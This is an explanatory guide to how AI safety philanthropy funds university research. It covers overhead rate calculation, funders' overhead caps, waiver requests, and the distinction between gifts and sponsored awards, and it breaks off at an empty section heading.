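# How AI safety philanthropy pays for university research: overhead, gifts, grants and nonprofit routes

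## How universities set and charge overhead

Overhead is the part of a research award that pays for what a project shares with the rest of the university, such as buildings, electricity, the library and the accounts office. US universities add it to outside research money as a percentage, which is often above 50 on federal grants. Philanthropic funders support a good deal of the academic work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and the main ones pay only about 10 percent in overhead. So even when a foundation and a professor agree about the research, they still have to decide how to send the money. The foundation can give the university a gift or a grant under a formal agreement, or it can fund another charity that buys things for the lab or passes the money on.

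When a foundation funds an alignment researcher at a US university, the amount left for research depends on the university's overhead rate and which costs the rate applies to. The foundation has no say in either. For federal awards, both are set by federal rules and a negotiation between the university and a federal agency, and many universities quote the same terms to other funders. Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) requires every sponsored award (money under an agreement with a work plan, a budget and duties to the funder) to bear the full rate unless the university approves a waiver. Gifts bear a separate charge.

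A foundation can offer to pay less than the full overhead rate, but someone at the university has to agree, and that person is seldom the professor. Carnegie Mellon expects full overhead in all sponsored research budgets, according to its *Rates and Fees*. When a non-federal sponsor pays less than the federal rate, the professor's school or college has to cover part of the difference, so the dean has a reason to care about a foundation's terms even when the professor is happy with them.

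### Direct and indirect costs

Direct costs are the expenses of a single project. In a machine learning group, they include a postdoc's salary, a doctoral student's pay and tuition, hours on rented graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models), fees for querying a commercial model, and flights to a conference. A theory group may spend almost its entire budget on salaries, with some money for travel and occasional visitors.

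Indirect costs, which US universities also call facilities and administrative (F&A) costs, serve many projects at once. They include the heating in the postdoc's office, the payroll staff who pay the postdoc, and the lawyers who read the funder's agreement. The federal definition, in eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), counts a cost as indirect if it has a common purpose and tracing it to particular projects would take work out of proportion to the result. For example, a university could meter the electricity in each professor's office, but the information wouldn't justify the work.

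Under the same rules, universities must charge computer costs, travel and technical staff salaries as direct costs when they can tie them to a specific project. Office supplies, postage and memberships are normally indirect costs. A university must treat the same kind of cost consistently in similar circumstances, which limits how far a professor can move shared expenses into a project budget to make up for a funder that pays little overhead.

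### From the accounts to a rate

In 1958 the US government began to pay overhead as a uniform percentage of direct costs, and in 1966 it switched to a separate rate for each university, as Graddy-Reed, Feldman and colleagues recount in *The Distribution of Indirect Cost Recovery in Academic Research*. Japan adds a flat 30 percent to direct costs, while British universities calculate the indirect costs of each project and include them in its budget.

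To set its overhead rate, an American university first sorts its shared costs into pools prescribed by federal rules. The facilities pools cover depreciation of buildings and equipment, interest on building debt, operation and maintenance, and the library. The administrative pools cover the central offices (president, finance, personnel, legal), the offices of deans and departments, the staff who manage sponsored awards, and student services. For professors' administrative work, including writing grant proposals, the rules allow a flat 3.6 percent of eligible direct costs without documentation.

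The accountants then divide each pool among the university's main functions, chiefly teaching and research. They normally divide depreciation and maintenance according to floor space. If research occupies 40 percent of a building's usable area, they assign it 40 percent of the building's depreciation. They divide general administration in proportion to spending. Student services normally go to teaching, so they add little or nothing to the research rate. The research rate is the total research share of all the pools divided by the eligible direct costs of all organized research, which is research that the university budgets and accounts for separately.

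A hypothetical university's research projects have eligible direct costs of $400 million a year. The research share of its facilities pools is $128 million, or 32 percent of that base, and the research share of its administrative pools is $116 million, or 29 percent. Together these would make a rate of 61 percent, but federal rules limit the administrative part to 26 percent, so the rate is 58 percent. The university has to cover the other three percentage points with its own money.

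The federal limit on universities' administrative costs dates from 1991, and no other recipients of federal money have one. The consultancy Attain Partners (2026) traces this kind of federal tightening to highly publicised examples of particular charges. Graddy-Reed and colleagues describe the best known example, in which Stanford charged depreciation on a university yacht to a federal research account. Universities can skip part of the paperwork by accepting a fixed administrative allowance of 95 percent of their last negotiated administrative rate, up to a maximum of 24 percent.

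Under a defence procurement rule that Boise State University quotes, the 26 percent administrative limit does not apply to Defense Department contracts. Some universities therefore publish a "capped" rate for most federal awards and an "uncapped" one for those contracts. A foundation can ignore the uncapped rate. "Capped" here refers to the administrative limit, not to an overhead cap, which is the highest percentage a funder will pay.

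The denominator of the overhead rate must include all the research that uses the shared facilities, whoever pays for it. A foundation's project adds its full eligible direct costs to the denominator, even if the foundation pays only 10 percent overhead on them. The university therefore cannot raise the rate it charges the government by excluding awards that pay little overhead, and federal rules require it to design the calculation so that federal money does not subsidise other sponsors.

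A university normally averages its overhead costs into one on-campus rate for organized research, so a group that proves theorems about learning algorithms pays the same percentage as a chemistry laboratory with fume hoods and hazardous waste. Graddy-Reed and colleagues report that some researchers suspect they are subsidizing colleagues who use costlier facilities. The suspicion is reasonable for a theory group, because nearly all of its budget is salaries, which bear the full rate, and it needs little beyond offices and a library. But it still uses the payroll, legal and grants offices like any other group, so the complaint is stronger against the facilities part of the rate than against the administrative part.

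### Negotiation and the life of a rate

The university submits its calculation to one federal agency, which negotiates a rate on behalf of all federal agencies. For most universities, this is either the Department of Health and Human Services or the Defense Department's Office of Naval Research, normally depending on which department gave the university more money over the previous three years. The assignment lasts five years. The negotiated rate is the percentage that the university may add to the eligible direct costs of federal awards.

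Overhead rates come in several forms. A predetermined rate usually holds for two to four years, so the university and the federal government don't have to renegotiate every year. With a fixed rate, if the university recovers too much or too little in one year, the difference can be carried into a later rate. The university charges a provisional rate until the two sides agree on one. A federal award normally keeps the negotiated rate in force at its start until it comes up for competitive renewal, even if the university's rate changes the next year.

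Corrections and changes in underlying costs can raise or lower a rate substantially. Carnegie Mellon University's *Facilities and Administrative (F&A), Fringe and Other Rates* lists a capped on-campus rate of 61.4 percent for the 2017 fiscal year, 50.3 percent for 2022 and 53.0 percent for 2026. A funder who remembers a university's rate from an earlier grant may need to look it up again.

Federal agencies tried in 2025 to replace negotiated overhead rates with a flat 15 percent, but courts have so far blocked them, as Zhang (2026) reports in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*.

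Universities negotiate a second, lower rate for work done off campus, because such work makes less use of their buildings. Which rate applies depends on who provides the space. UCSF's *Chart of Project Types and F&A Cost Rates* quotes a federal agreement that applies the off-campus rate to projects in facilities the university neither owns nor leases. The agreement also has a provision for leased space whose rent the project pays directly. An alignment group that works from a nonprofit's office might qualify for the lower rate. A campus project probably doesn't qualify just because a postdoc prefers to work from home. The grants office will want to settle which rate applies before the proposal goes out.

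### Which costs bear the rate

The negotiated rate does not apply to the whole budget. It applies to modified total direct costs, the part of direct costs that remains after certain exclusions. Salaries, benefits, materials, supplies, services and travel are all in. The exclusions most relevant to an alignment group are these:

- equipment that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000 per unit, or less where the university's own accounting threshold is lower;
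- tuition, scholarships and fellowships;
- participant support, such as stipends and travel for people who attend a summer school or workshop but do not carry out the project;
- the part of each subgrant above the first $50,000, a subgrant being a share of the award that the university passes to another organisation to do some of the work.

Universities also don't charge overhead on capital expenditures or rental costs. They charge it on the salary of a doctoral student who works as a research assistant but not on the student's tuition, so a budget built around students incurs less overhead than one of the same size built around postdocs.

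The federal text in force in July 2026 uses the $50,000 and $10,000 figures, but they do not yet apply to every award. The subgrant figure was previously $25,000. At Oregon State University, the new definitions took effect only on 1 July 2026, according to Ho’a and Tumer (2026), *Facilities & Administration (F & A) Rates FY26-FY29*. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* applies the $50,000 figure to awards that start on or after that date but keeps $25,000 for all National Institutes of Health awards. At a 60 percent rate, the change raises the overhead on a subgrant of $50,000 or more from $15,000 to $30,000. The limit applies to each subgrant separately, so a project with five subgrants of that size pays $30,000 on each.

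A wider rewrite of the federal grant rules is pending, but a law signed on 2 September 2026 bars the White House budget office from completing it before 11 December (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The current thresholds therefore apply until at least that date.

### Servers and cloud computing

For a group that trains or tests models, the equipment exclusion can determine whether it buys servers or cloud computing. An $80,000 server is equipment and bears no overhead. Cloud computing is a service, and services are in the base, so at a 60 percent overhead rate, $80,000 of cloud time costs the award $128,000.

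A $6,000 workstation is exempt from overhead as equipment at a university with a $5,000 equipment threshold, but is charged overhead as a supply at one with a $10,000 threshold. The cost of a machine includes the attachments and accessories that make it usable for its purpose, so graphics cards bought as part of a new server can be exempt too, while a cheap card bought later as a spare would normally be a supply. Rental costs are also exempt, but universities generally book cloud computing as a service. A professor might argue that it is the rental of a computer, though it would be risky to base a budget on that argument without the grants office's agreement.

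Excluding purchased servers from the overhead base while including cloud computing is hard to defend on the basis of what each costs a university. A server in a campus machine room needs floor space, power, cooling and somebody to look after it, and much of that cost ends up in the overhead pools, whereas a cloud account needs a purchase order and a monthly invoice. The rules exclude equipment because a single large purchase would swell the base without a matching increase in shared costs. The federal rules for nonprofit organisations class capital expenditures and large subgrants together as "distorting items" for that reason. A large cloud bill distorts the base in much the same way, but the definition does not exclude it. To exclude it from the federal base, a university would have to show that charging overhead on it caused a serious inequity, and get its federal agency's approval.

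A university has more freedom with a private funder, since it can waive its own overhead charge. A professor who expects to spend heavily on cloud computing can ask the university to waive overhead on that expense alone, and should ask before the budget goes to the funder.

Buying a server is not always the better choice, because it loses value quickly and may stand idle between experiments. Under federal funding, general-purpose equipment, including IT systems, is typically not allowed as a direct cost, according to UC Riverside's *Direct Costs*. Equipment used only for research is in a different category, so a server that runs only experiments is much easier to justify as a direct cost than an office laptop. Private funders can set their own rules on this.

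### Current rates, and what they take from an award

The overhead rates below are for federally funded research on campus. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego and Stanford publish their own rates, and Stanford's come from its *Rates* page (2021, updated August 2025). UC Berkeley's rate comes from *Contracts & Grants*, the grants page of the Lawrence Hall of Science, the university's public science centre.

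| University | Period or agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | July 2026 to June 2027, provisional | 62.0% |
| UC Berkeley (Lawrence Hall of Science) | Agreement of April 2024 | 60.5% |
| UC San Diego | July 2026 to June 2027 | 60.0% |
| Stanford University | Fiscal year to August 2026 | 54.0% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Fiscal year to June 2026, capped | 53.0% |

MIT's rate for awards from the Department of Health and Human Services is slightly lower, at 61.3 percent. Off-campus rates differ much more: 5.9 percent at MIT for most sponsors, 26.0 percent at Carnegie Mellon and 28.8 percent at Stanford. Carnegie Mellon's on-campus rate for non-federal sponsors is 63.0 percent, ten points above its capped federal rate. A foundation with no overhead policy of its own could therefore be quoted a higher rate than the government is.

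Overhead at a 50 percent rate is at most one third of an award, though people often read the rate as half. The university adds 50 percent to the direct costs, so $100 of direct costs brings $50 of overhead, which is one third of the $150 total. The share is smaller if any direct costs are excluded from the overhead calculation.

If the university charges 60 percent and every direct cost is eligible, the foundation's $1 million covers $625,000 of direct costs and $375,000 of overhead. If the project includes $200,000 of tuition and servers, which are exempt from overhead, the rate applies to only $500,000 of direct costs. Overhead then falls to $300,000, and total direct costs rise to $700,000. Graddy-Reed and colleagues call overhead as a share of all direct costs the effective rate. In the second budget it is about 43 percent, compared with a negotiated rate of 60 percent.

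## What philanthropic funders' overhead caps allow

A funder with an overhead cap pays a lower overhead rate than the university normally charges. At a 60 percent rate, a $1 million award covers $625,000 of direct costs. The same award covers about $909,000 under the 10 percent cap set by Coefficient Giving, one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety.

### Coefficient Giving's limit

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) limits a university's overhead to 10 percent of total direct costs under its *Policy on Indirect Costs*. Setting aside 10 percent of the whole award for overhead is therefore too much. In the funder's example, a request for $110 that includes $10 of overhead is acceptable, because $10 is 10 percent of the remaining $100. A request for $100 that includes $10 of overhead exceeds the limit, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90.

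The university also cannot charge overhead on money it passes to subgrantees or subcontractors. If it has direct costs of $500,000 and passes $200,000 of that to a partner, it can charge 10 percent on the other $300,000, or $30,000. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* had the same 10 percent limit in April 2024 but no rule about subgrants, so the funder added that rule between then and July 2026. If a professor renews an older grant with a partner university, the old budget may include overhead that is no longer allowed.

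Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes the 10 percent overhead limit for universities as "non-negotiable". Other organisations typically get up to 15 percent of total direct costs. The university limit applies even to small grants. Open Philanthropy used it for grants to develop university courses, including courses on AI alignment, and expected these grants to be roughly $30,000 to $50,000 for a mid-career academic. On a $50,000 grant, including overhead, the university could keep at most $4,545. A grant of that size still needs an agreement, an account and somebody to check the spending, so a percentage cap covers a smaller share of administrative costs on small grants than on large ones.

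### Other funders' caps

Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays no overhead unless the award agreement expressly permits it, according to its *FAQs*. Overhead is then limited to 10 percent of the total award, and the university must get the rate approved in advance and show it as a line in the budget. Schmidt's call for research on trustworthy AI does allow overhead, up to $100,000 on a $1 million award, according to the *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That limit is for "the entire project", so a lead university and its partners probably have to share it.

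Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety among other fields, may pay overhead depending on the type of organisation. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) caps overhead at 10 percent of direct research costs and requires that overhead directly support the funded activity.

In a joint call, applicants may not know whose cap will apply. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact, ran one in 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* limits overhead to 10 percent only for projects that Schmidt funds. The foundation stated no cap of its own, and any of the funders could add terms when making an award. A budget with 10 percent overhead was therefore safe, but it could cost the university overhead that another funder would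 have paid. An applicant could ask the grants office to approve two versions of the budget.

The AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies and philanthropies finance, also stated no overhead cap in its November 2024 call for cybersecurity research. Its *RFP* (2024) set only a maximum budget of $600,000. If overhead applied to all direct costs, that budget would cover $375,000 of them at a 60 percent rate, compared with about $545,000 under a 10 percent cap. The fund is now a minor source of money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over its management in 2025 and says in *AI Safety Fund* that the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects.

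The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, allowed up to 15 percent for overhead in its 2015 call, *An International Request for Proposals*. The call did not specify what the 15 percent was a percentage of. The institute's *Grants FAQ* gives the same figure in wording that matches the 2015 call, so applicants should check the terms of any new call.

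The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants that other entities then pay. In its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which it has since replaced, the fund asked charities with 100 or more employees to keep overhead to 15 percent of the total funding requested. Any research university is that large. The fund's March 2026 guidance has no overhead rule.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a coalition of funders called the Alignment Project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim no overhead, claim a standard 20 percent of labour costs, or calculate their own figure for AISI to review. The 20 percent option needs no further documents and is faster to process. It is worth much more to a theory group than to one that spends heavily on computing. A university with £400,000 of direct costs can claim £80,000 if all of the money is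 for staff. If £300,000 is for cloud computing and the rest is for staff, it can claim only £20,000, or 5 percent of direct costs. The Alignment Project is closed to applications, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Two earlier funders also capped overhead at 10 percent. The FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, said it would copy Open Philanthropy's policy. OpenAI set the same limit for its Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and told applicants to confirm the limit with their universities before applying.

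The MacArthur Foundation, a large general-purpose US foundation, pays much more. Its *Indirect Cost Policy* adds 29 percent to the project costs of nonprofit grantees. The foundation commissioned a study of tax filings from more than 130,000 US nonprofits, which found that 29 percent was the lowest overhead rate associated with financially healthy organisations. The study covered nonprofits in general, and a research university with laboratories and a library may have quite different costs. The 29 percent is a flat allowance, and an organisation with a lower documented rate can generally spend the difference on its general operations, according to the foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy FAQs*.

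The table shows the most overhead each funder would pay within a total award of $1 million, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Funder | Stated limit | Maximum in a $1 million award |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% of total direct costs | $91,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10% of the total award, if agreed in writing | $100,000 |
| Foresight Institute | 10% of direct research costs | $91,000 |
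| Future of Life Institute | 15%, base not specified | $130,000 or $150,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 15% of the total request for large charities, on a superseded form | $150,000 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | None of its own in the 2026 joint call | No stated limit, or $100,000 if Schmidt pays |
| AI Safety Fund | None in the November 2024 call | No stated limit, but budgets stop at $600,000 |
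| Alignment Project (UK) | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated figure | $167,000 under the 20% option, if all direct costs are labour |
| OpenAI Fast Grants (closed) | 10% of total direct costs | $91,000 |
| FTX Future Fund (closed) | 10% of direct costs | $91,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation, for contrast | 29% of project costs | $225,000 |

### Converting between bases

Two 10 percent caps can allow different amounts of overhead because funders apply the percentage to different bases. In its example, Coefficient Giving rejects a $100 request that includes $10 of overhead, which is exactly the amount Schmidt Sciences allows.

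Let D be all direct costs, A the whole award including overhead, and M the eligible part of D, or modified total direct costs. With percentages written as decimals, the conversions are:

- A cap of c on all direct costs allows overhead of c × D, which is c / (1 + c) of the award.
- A cap of a on the whole award allows overhead of a × A, which is a / (1 − a) of all direct costs.
- A cap of m on modified total direct costs allows overhead of m × M, which is m × M / D of all direct costs.

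An overhead cap of 10 percent of direct costs equals 9.1 percent of the award. Caps of 10 and 15 percent of the award equal 11.1 and 17.6 percent of direct costs.

When a call fixes the size of the award, the professor has to calculate the direct costs from it. Under Coefficient Giving's cap, the direct costs are the award divided by 1.1, and under Schmidt's they are the award multiplied by 0.9.

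Converting a rate to modified total direct costs is harder, because the conversion depends on what the project buys. In the earlier budget, $500,000 of the $700,000 in direct costs counts toward modified total direct costs. Coefficient Giving allows $70,000 of overhead, which is 14 percent of that $500,000. If a university's budgeting software applies every rate to modified total direct costs and somebody enters 10 percent, the university requests only $50,000 and gives up $20,000 that the funder would have paid. Schmidt would allow about $77,800 on the same direct costs.

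Some funders use two cost bases in one policy. Reflective, a funder of climate research, generally pays 10 percent of total direct costs. According to Reflective's *Indirect Cost Policy*, a university that submits its federal rate agreement can request more, up to 20 percent of modified total direct costs. On the $700,000 project, that maximum would be $100,000. The second formula gives more only if more than half of the direct costs count toward the modified total, so a university would receive more under the 10 percent formula for a project that spends mainly on servers and tuition.

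### Why funders publish their caps

When the Future Fund announced its overhead limit in 2022, applicants asked why the limit covered universities and not other nonprofits. One participant in the online discussion, who was about 80 percent sure, argued that universities take a percentage of every grant by rule and that this money serves the institution rather than the grant's purpose. On this account, publishing a low rate lets a funder get around the rule and gives the professor something to negotiate with, so more of the money reaches the research. The participant thought funders didn't need a limit for ordinary nonprofits because they could tell those grantees to spend the money usefully.

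The argument about negotiation is convincing. The claim that overhead does nothing for the project is too strong, since overhead pays for services the project uses. A more careful claim is that the funder values another dollar of alignment research more than another dollar of general university spending. That supports a low cap, but not 10 percent in particular, and the same participant wondered whether universities would accept 5 percent or zero from Open Philanthropy. The contrast with nonprofits is also weaker now that Coefficient Giving typically limits their overhead to 15 percent.

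Publishing a cap works because many universities accept a reduced rate only when the funder has a written policy that applies to everyone. In 2022 the University of British Columbia made an exception to its standard rate if the funder's application form clearly stated a different one for all applicants. Stanford kept a list of pre-approved waivers and added a foundation's policy to the list after reviewing it. Requiring a policy saves the university from bargaining over each award. If it gave one foundation a discount for asking, others would ask too. Under a uniform cap, the university also knows that no competitor is getting better terms, so it has little to gain by holding out.

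George Mason University's dated list of sponsors' overhead limits shows what a grants office looks for. It lists the American Association for Cancer Research as allowing at most 10 percent of the total budget. It lists the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety as having no maximum rate but taking total cost into account. The second entry is of little use to a professor because it implies that a cheaper proposal might do better but doesn't give the university a reason to charge less overhead.

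A donor who doesn't know about this convention may pay the full rate. A policy can be very short. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023), from a charity evaluator that also makes grants, is a single paragraph that defines indirect costs and limits them to 10 percent of total direct costs for universities. Kavli Foundation's *Indirect Rate Policy* allows 15 percent of direct project expenses and calls both the rate and its application "non-negotiable". Astera Institute's *Our Indirect Costs Policy* uses almost the same wording as Schmidt's. A new funder could do the same, provided it applies the policy to every university. The policy should give the percentage, the base, the date and the treatment of subgrants.

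The funder that sets an overhead cap may not be the one that pays the grant. Coefficient Giving typically recommends grants to other entities, which then pay them. These include donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. A grants office that looks up the payer may not find Coefficient Giving's 10 percent limit, so the professor should send the policy with the proposal and explain who will pay.

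### Requesting a waiver

If the funder has no written policy, or the university hasn't approved that policy, the professor needs a waiver, which is permission to charge less than the full rate. Procedures vary, but the professor usually prepares the request with the department's research administrator. They name the funder, give the proposed rate and base, attach any written policy, explain why the university should accept the award, and state how much overhead the university would give up. With a $70,000 limit on the $700,000 project, the university would give up $230,000 of the $300,000 it would collect at a 60 percent rate.

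The department chair and the dean normally sign first, because their budgets may have to cover some of the difference. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, for example, says that the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the engineering school pay most of the cost of the staff and infrastructure their professors use. The university's senior research officer or the head of the sponsored projects office usually gives final approval.

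The best reasons for a waiver are ones that matter to the people who sign it. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a research brief from the largest US teachers' union, lists several reasons universities may accept low rates: to support junior faculty or fields with few other funders, to build a relationship that leads to larger grants, or to keep up with universities that already accept the same terms. An assistant professor working on alignment theory could reasonably cite all of these. "The funder won't pay more" is a weaker reason if the funder has never put that in writing.

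Applicants should ask the university to accept the funder's overhead rate before they submit the proposal. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) advised applicants to involve their research offices early, particularly on overhead, although they could send an initial expression of interest without every approval. If the university refuses, asking Coefficient Giving for a higher rate is unlikely to help. The dean might pay the difference from school funds, or the funder might use another route. The Future of Life Institute offered to tell applicants about other organisations that could administer a grant if its 15 percent limit was a problem.

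### Budgeting shared costs as direct

A grant with an overhead cap can still pay for a project's own administration. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as general operating and administrative expenses that are "not directly allocated to or identified with a specific project". If a project needs a coordinator to run its workshops, manage its computing accounts and collect results from partners, that person's time is a direct cost. If the coordinator's salary and benefits come to $90,000 and a quarter of their time goes to the project, that adds $22,500 to the direct costs, and the university can charge another 10%, or $2,250, in overhead.

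AISI treats project managers the same way. They can go under personnel if they directly support the project, while other back-office staff belong in overhead. Under federal rules, administrative salaries are normally indirect costs, but a university can charge them directly if the work is integral to the project and the university can identify the person with the project and doesn't also recover the salary through overhead. Following these conditions for foundation grants too will make a university's budgets easier to defend.

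Under MacArthur's test, a cost is specific to a project if it would not exist without the project. The coordinator's salary passes if the university hires her for the project or moves her to it from other work. Five percent of the department accountant's salary does not pass if the accountant would do the same job anyway and the university already counts that salary in its overhead.

MacArthur also lets nonprofits include a share of rent, utilities and depreciation in project costs if they divide these sensibly, for example by staff time or floor space. A professor who copies this into a university budget may charge for the same costs twice, because the university's overhead normally includes them already. Off-campus space that the university rents only for the project is easier to justify.

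Shared computing can be a proper direct cost when the university measures its use. If a campus cluster bills all users at the same hourly rate, the grant can pay for the project's hours, and the rate can include the technicians who keep the machines running. But a flat "infrastructure fee" of 15 percent on every foundation grant isn't based on what the project used, and it rises with the budget just as overhead does, so calling it a direct cost evades the cap. Directly charging the grant for a coordinator who does general paperwork for the dean's office also evades the cap.

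The safest course is to describe such costs plainly in the budget before the funder approves it. Coefficient Giving offers a budget template, and its grants staff help applicants with any questions. If the professor realises only after the grant has started that the project needs a coordinator, they should ask the programme officer before moving money into a new budget line.

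## Gift or sponsored award: how the university decides and what it deducts

If a university accepts a foundation's money as a gift, it deducts a gift charge instead of overhead, and the professor doesn't have to ask for a waiver. Stanford's gift charge is 8 percent and its overhead rate is 54 percent, so a gift from a foundation with no overhead policy can leave a lab with far more money. The lab gains much less if the foundation caps overhead at 10 percent, and at some universities a gift would leave less for research than a capped award.

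The university decides whether money is a gift by looking at the terms attached to it, whatever the funder calls it. Stanford University warns its staff that donors sometimes write "grant" when the money qualifies as a gift, and vice versa. According to the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), private foundations call almost all their charitable payments grants, including those the university records as gifts. Companies sometimes do the opposite, offering a "gift" but asking for deliverables in return.

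### The tests

A sponsored award at Stanford typically starts from a statement of work, a detailed plan that the university commits to carrying out. A professor can also send a proposal to a possible donor, but with a gift both sides understand that the proposal only describes the research, so the group can drop a line of inquiry without breaking a promise.

Funders also supervise sponsored awards more closely than gifts. The university typically keeps to a line-item budget, sends regular financial reports, accepts audits and returns any money left at the end of the project. A donor gets occasional progress reports and a summary of spending, which Stanford treats as good stewardship, not a contractual duty. Sponsored agreements usually also settle who owns the project's equipment, data, reports and inventions, whereas a donor gets no rights in them. Stanford weighs these conditions together,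 along with the funder's intent, and can call an award sponsored even if some of them are absent.

Stanford's definition depends on the sponsor getting something of value in return for its money. That fits a company that wants a licence better than a foundation that only wants the research to happen. Columbia University's *Distinguishing Gifts from Sponsored Projects* (2008, revised 2021) puts more weight on control. Under this policy, a foundation that gets nothing in return is still making a sponsored award if the university must meet certain requirements to be entitled to the money, and the funder can take the money back or stop paying if the university doesn't meet them.

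Columbia calls these requirements barriers. They include research milestones, a duty to follow the funder's work plan or expense rules, and a condition that a particular person do or oversee the work. Progress reports, line-item budgets, deadlines and audits may not be barriers if they only let the funder check that the university is following the agreement. But Columbia will still process an agreement as sponsored if such terms suggest that the funder has kept some control.

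Under Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011, revised 2023), a donor cannot recover unspent gift money, and a gift generally has no deadline. If the funder will periodically approve the research or how the group spends the money, Harvard would probably classify the award as sponsored, even if the funder's letter contains little detail.

The University of California, whose campuses include Berkeley, UCLA and UC San Diego, has a short list of conditions that always make an award sponsored:

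- the money comes from the US federal government;
- the work involves testing or evaluating proprietary materials, including software, that the funder supplies;
- the funder gets rights in the university's intellectual property, or directs how the university publishes or manages its results.

The software condition matters for AI safety. If an AI company pays a Berkeley group to look for dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model that the company supplies, the university has to treat the money as a sponsored award, even if the company sets no deadline and asks for no report. The money could be a gift if the group studied openly available models instead.

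Other features of an award make it more or less likely to be a gift, but don't settle the question. A precise scope of work, a fixed period, line-item reporting and a duty to return unspent money all suggest a sponsored award. When classifying an award, the University of California disregards some clauses, including the right to audit financial records and the requirement to spend the money on its stated purpose. But *Gifts vs. Grants* (Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues, 2017), a presentation by MIT staff on research administration there, lists audit terms as a sign of a grant because they require the university to track the money separately.

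The law allows such differences. In a 1960 tax case, the US Supreme Court declined to give a definitive test for what counts as a gift, and Canizares and colleagues summed up its guidance as "Good luck, you are on your own!" A funder therefore can't assume that one university will accept a letter as a gift because another did.

Universities have less room for judgement when the money comes from a government. Stanford treats anything from a US federal, state or local agency as a sponsored project. The University of California does this automatically only for federal money. Funding from states, local agencies and foreign governments suggests a sponsored award there but doesn't settle the classification. A Berkeley professor with money from the British government's Alignment Project should therefore expect a sponsored award.

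Columbia, Harvard and the University of California don't consider how much overhead a funder allows when they decide whether money is a gift or a sponsored award. It can be a gift whether the funder caps overhead at 10 percent or offers to pay the full rate. Harvard acknowledges that funders and professors may prefer one category because of the difference in charges, but it forbids staff to take that into account. The University of California forbids its employees to mislabel money to avoid overhead or gift fees.

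Stanford staff answer a set of questions in an online system. If the answers suggest a sponsored project, or the staff member is unsure, the system sends the case to the research office for a final decision. At Harvard, the provost and the chief financial officer settle disputes that other offices can't. The professor can explain the project at any of these stages but can't accept the money personally. Columbia and the University of California both count private grants in their fundraising totals, which gives their fundraising offices less reason to push for an award to be classified as a gift.

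### Two letters for one project

Suppose a professor called Ellery wants to use a language model's internal activity to detect when the model is deceiving its user, and two foundations each offer $660,000 for the project.

> **Tidewater Fund.** We are pleased to make a grant of $660,000 to the University for Professor Ellery's research on deception by language models. The professor's proposal describes work that the group may do, but does not commit the group to particular experiments or spending. The University will own all results and data. Once a year, please send us a short account of the group's progress and its total spending. If the research programme ends before the money runs out, the department chair will direct the rest to related work. The University may deduct its usual charge on gifts.

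> **Calloway Foundation.** We are pleased to make a gift of $660,000 to the University for Professor Ellery's project on deception by language models, from 1 September 2027 to 31 August 2029. The University will carry out the attached work plan and ask us before moving money between budget lines. It will deliver a set of 2,000 test questions by June 2028, and we will pay the second half of the money once we have approved them. It will send us quarterly accounts, which we may audit, and return any money left at the end date. It will license to us any software the project produces. Overhead may not exceed 10 percent of direct costs.

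The payment that Tidewater calls a grant is a gift, and the one that Calloway calls a gift is a sponsored award. Both letters limit the money to one subject, which is allowed for a gift. Tidewater asks only for the kind of report that any donor might get, and its sentence about the proposal removes the commitment that a work plan would create. Naming Ellery might be a problem at Columbia, where requiring a particular person to do the work is a barrier. Tidewater could avoid this by supporting the department's research on the subject, but it would be less sure that the money would reach Ellery.

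The licence in Calloway's letter would be enough on its own to make the money a sponsored award at the University of California. The test questions are a deliverable, and they are also a barrier under Columbia's policy because half the money depends on Calloway's approval of them. At Stanford, the binding plan, the control over budget lines, the return of leftover money and the audit clause all count towards classifying the money as a sponsored award. The audit clause doesn't count at the University of California, and the overhead cap doesn't count at Stanford or the University of California.

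To make a gift, Calloway would have to drop the licence, the deliverable, the conditional payment and the return of unspent money. It would also have to turn the plan and budget into a description, and should drop the end date or state it as an expectation. It could keep the purpose, ask for a yearly report and, at a University of California campus, keep the right to audit. If Tidewater changed its letter only by asking to approve the group's experiments every January, Harvard would probably classify the award as sponsored.

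If Calloway needs the test questions but is willing to leave the rest of the research open, it can split the money. Columbia and Harvard both allow funding that is partly a gift and partly a sponsored award. Harvard gives each part its own agreement and manages the two separately. Calloway might pay $160,000 for the test questions under a contract and give the other $500,000 as a gift.

At Stanford's rates, Tidewater's gift would leave about $611,000 for research. Calloway's award would leave $600,000 if the university accepted the 10 percent cap, and about $429,000 if Calloway had to pay the full rate and overhead applied to every cost. For a funder whose cap is accepted, the freedom a gift gives the group is a better reason to choose one than the extra $11,000.

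### Conditions-of-gift letters

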